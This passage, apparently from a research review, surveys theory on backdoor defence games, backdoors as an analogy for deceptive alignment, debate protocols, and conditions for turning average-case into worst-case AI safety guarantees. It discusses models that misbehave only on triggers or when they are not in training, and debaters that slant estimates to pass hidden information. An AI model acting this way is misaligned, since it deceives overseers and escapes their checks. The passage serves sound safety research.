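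3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that differs from the original at the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

The random choice of trigger makes defence possible. Suppose each function in the class returns "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the original return "yes" on the trigger and the altered version return "yes" on some other input. Apart from rare coincidences, the defender would then see a random input on which the function returns "no", whether or not it had been altered, and could only guess which version they had.

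With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule gives yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. The defender's success rate can approach 100% if and only if ε becomes much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

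The defence uses the suspect function to label a random sample, learns a new function from that sample, and compares the two functions at the input in question. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker altered one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered one, and a function learned from a clean sample errs on at most about 0.5% of inputs. The defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote, which brings the chance of a mistake to about 1.5%. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input where the learned function fails.

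With limited computing time, any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is also efficiently defendable. Defence can be easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. An attacker who changes the tree's answer on very few inputs has to make the change at a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to count the questions and reject the input if there are too many.

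General circuits, which can represent any efficient program, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Even with the full code, the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. Lattice assumptions also imply limits on what inspecting a model can detect, because in some cases finding a backdoor would mean breaking post-quantum encryption.

The two papers limit the attacker in nearly opposite ways.

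| | Removing the backdoor | Recognising the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function and input distribution | set by nature, of a known kind | chosen by the attacker |
| Input in question | chosen by the attacker | random |
| Defender's view of the model | its outputs only | its complete description |
| Defender's aim | an answer the attacker can't influence | a decision about whether the backdoor is active |

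Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. The original function represents a fully cooperative model, and the trigger represents an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's triggers arise from its architecture and training data, so they aren't random. Defences based on learning are also unsatisfying, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

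They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how the model reaches its answer. The part of a model that detects that it is not in training might be active on a trigger but on almost no other inputs. Developers also have the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks and which might reveal what is hidden in the finished model. But there are few examples of such defences so far.

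### Debate, from average questions to every question

Self-correctors need a formula that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. AI debate instead uses arguments between two AI systems. They take opposite sides of a question too hard for a human to judge directly, and break the question down until they disagree about something simple enough for the human to settle.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by making the flaw too hard to locate. For example, it can claim that a large composite number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. A quick test proves that the number is composite, so at least one of these claims must be false, but finding a false one requires factoring the number.

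*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the second debater's job. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is badly wrong, so she gains little.

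The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the questions.

- **Provability:** some strategy available to Alice answers the original question and every subquestion correctly.
- **Stability:** if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for a fixed number ρ.

The claim "most studies support this drug" is stable with ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. If the studies are split almost evenly, a single mistake can reverse the conclusion. Honest provers need stability to win. Bob can defeat a dishonest prover without stability, but only on average over questions. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

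Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if Bob trains against whatever strategy she adopts and each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. The result is an average, so the remaining errors could all fall on the questions that matter most.

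A successor, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), removes that last weakness. It handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, so a majority do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and Bob has about a 26% chance of finding a lie by checking one at random. If she had named only 50 papers, a single lie could change the result, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The rules don't allow such a fragile argument. In general, Bob solves a small optimisation problem to decide how likely he should be to check each subclaim, and has at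 least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one.

Over five levels with ρ = 4, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times raises this to 99%. Checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each step would require judging almost 10 billion subclaims. Each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

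As in self-correction, the guarantee covers every question because the checker makes its own random choices. But the human judge must be right about whichever simple claim the debate ends on, and Alice has a lot of influence over what those claims are. The protocol extends reliable judgment of simple claims to complex ones, though it doesn't make a usually reliable judge always reliable.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, examine what happens when the judge makes mistakes during training. They construct problems on which a learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to dk. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. If d is 20 and the judge is wrong 1% of the time, the learner could be wrong on about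 20% of questions, up to a constant factor.

They also show that a winning strategy can exist without being learnable. In some of their examples, debaters who oppose each other can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. They also question the focus on worst-case computation, because they think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems. If an AI seems to solve them, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. That is a reason for theorists to study typical cases too.

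Even a correct verdict on every question would not determine which arguments the debaters use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with many different arguments and can choose among them for its own reasons. The paper shows that a debater in an earlier protocol with cross-examination can slant its estimates slightly without reducing its chance of winning. Each slant conveys very little information about a subject unrelated to the question, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

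### What an alignment version would need

These results suggest what a theorem would need in order to turn good average behaviour by an AI system into good behaviour everywhere.

1. **A definition of correct behaviour** that covers unusual inputs. Self-correction extends the pattern found in ordinary cases, which is a mistake wherever the right response is an exception to it.
2. **A distribution the developer can sample**, on which the system is known to behave well. The system must not behave differently because it recognises the queries as checks.
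3. **A rule for combining answers.** Linear functions have one, and debate replaces it with stable arguments. Nobody knows how to recover a good response to an arbitrary request from responses to random ones.
4. **Enough accuracy to survive the combination.** The correctors for linear functions and polynomials magnify small errors, and errors by a judge can multiply in the same way. A method of checking answers would relax this requirement, as it does for discrete logarithms.
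5. **Something outside the adversary's control.** In the backdoor papers this is either the correct function or the trigger, and in debate it is the random choice of subclaim. If a model's training produces both its goals and its triggers, the developer has to find some other source of independence.

Typical-case research could establish the second and fourth conditions by measuring how models behave and how accurate they are. The third is a problem for theorists. Progress on either the measurements or the theory would make the other more valuable, but this doesn't settle how researchers should divide their time while both are missing.

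The Alignment Research Center is working on a plan that would not need a rule for combining answers. Developers would train a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. The estimator has to withstand adversarial pressure, because training might otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

A low enough average failure rate can be almost as good as a worst-case guarantee. If a model caused a catastrophe on one input in 10^18, a service handling 100 million inputs a day would expect to wait about 27 million years for the first catastrophe. This estimate assumes that inputs keep coming from the distribution used to measure the failure rate, so it doesn't cover an attacker who could find a bad input and submit it deliberately.
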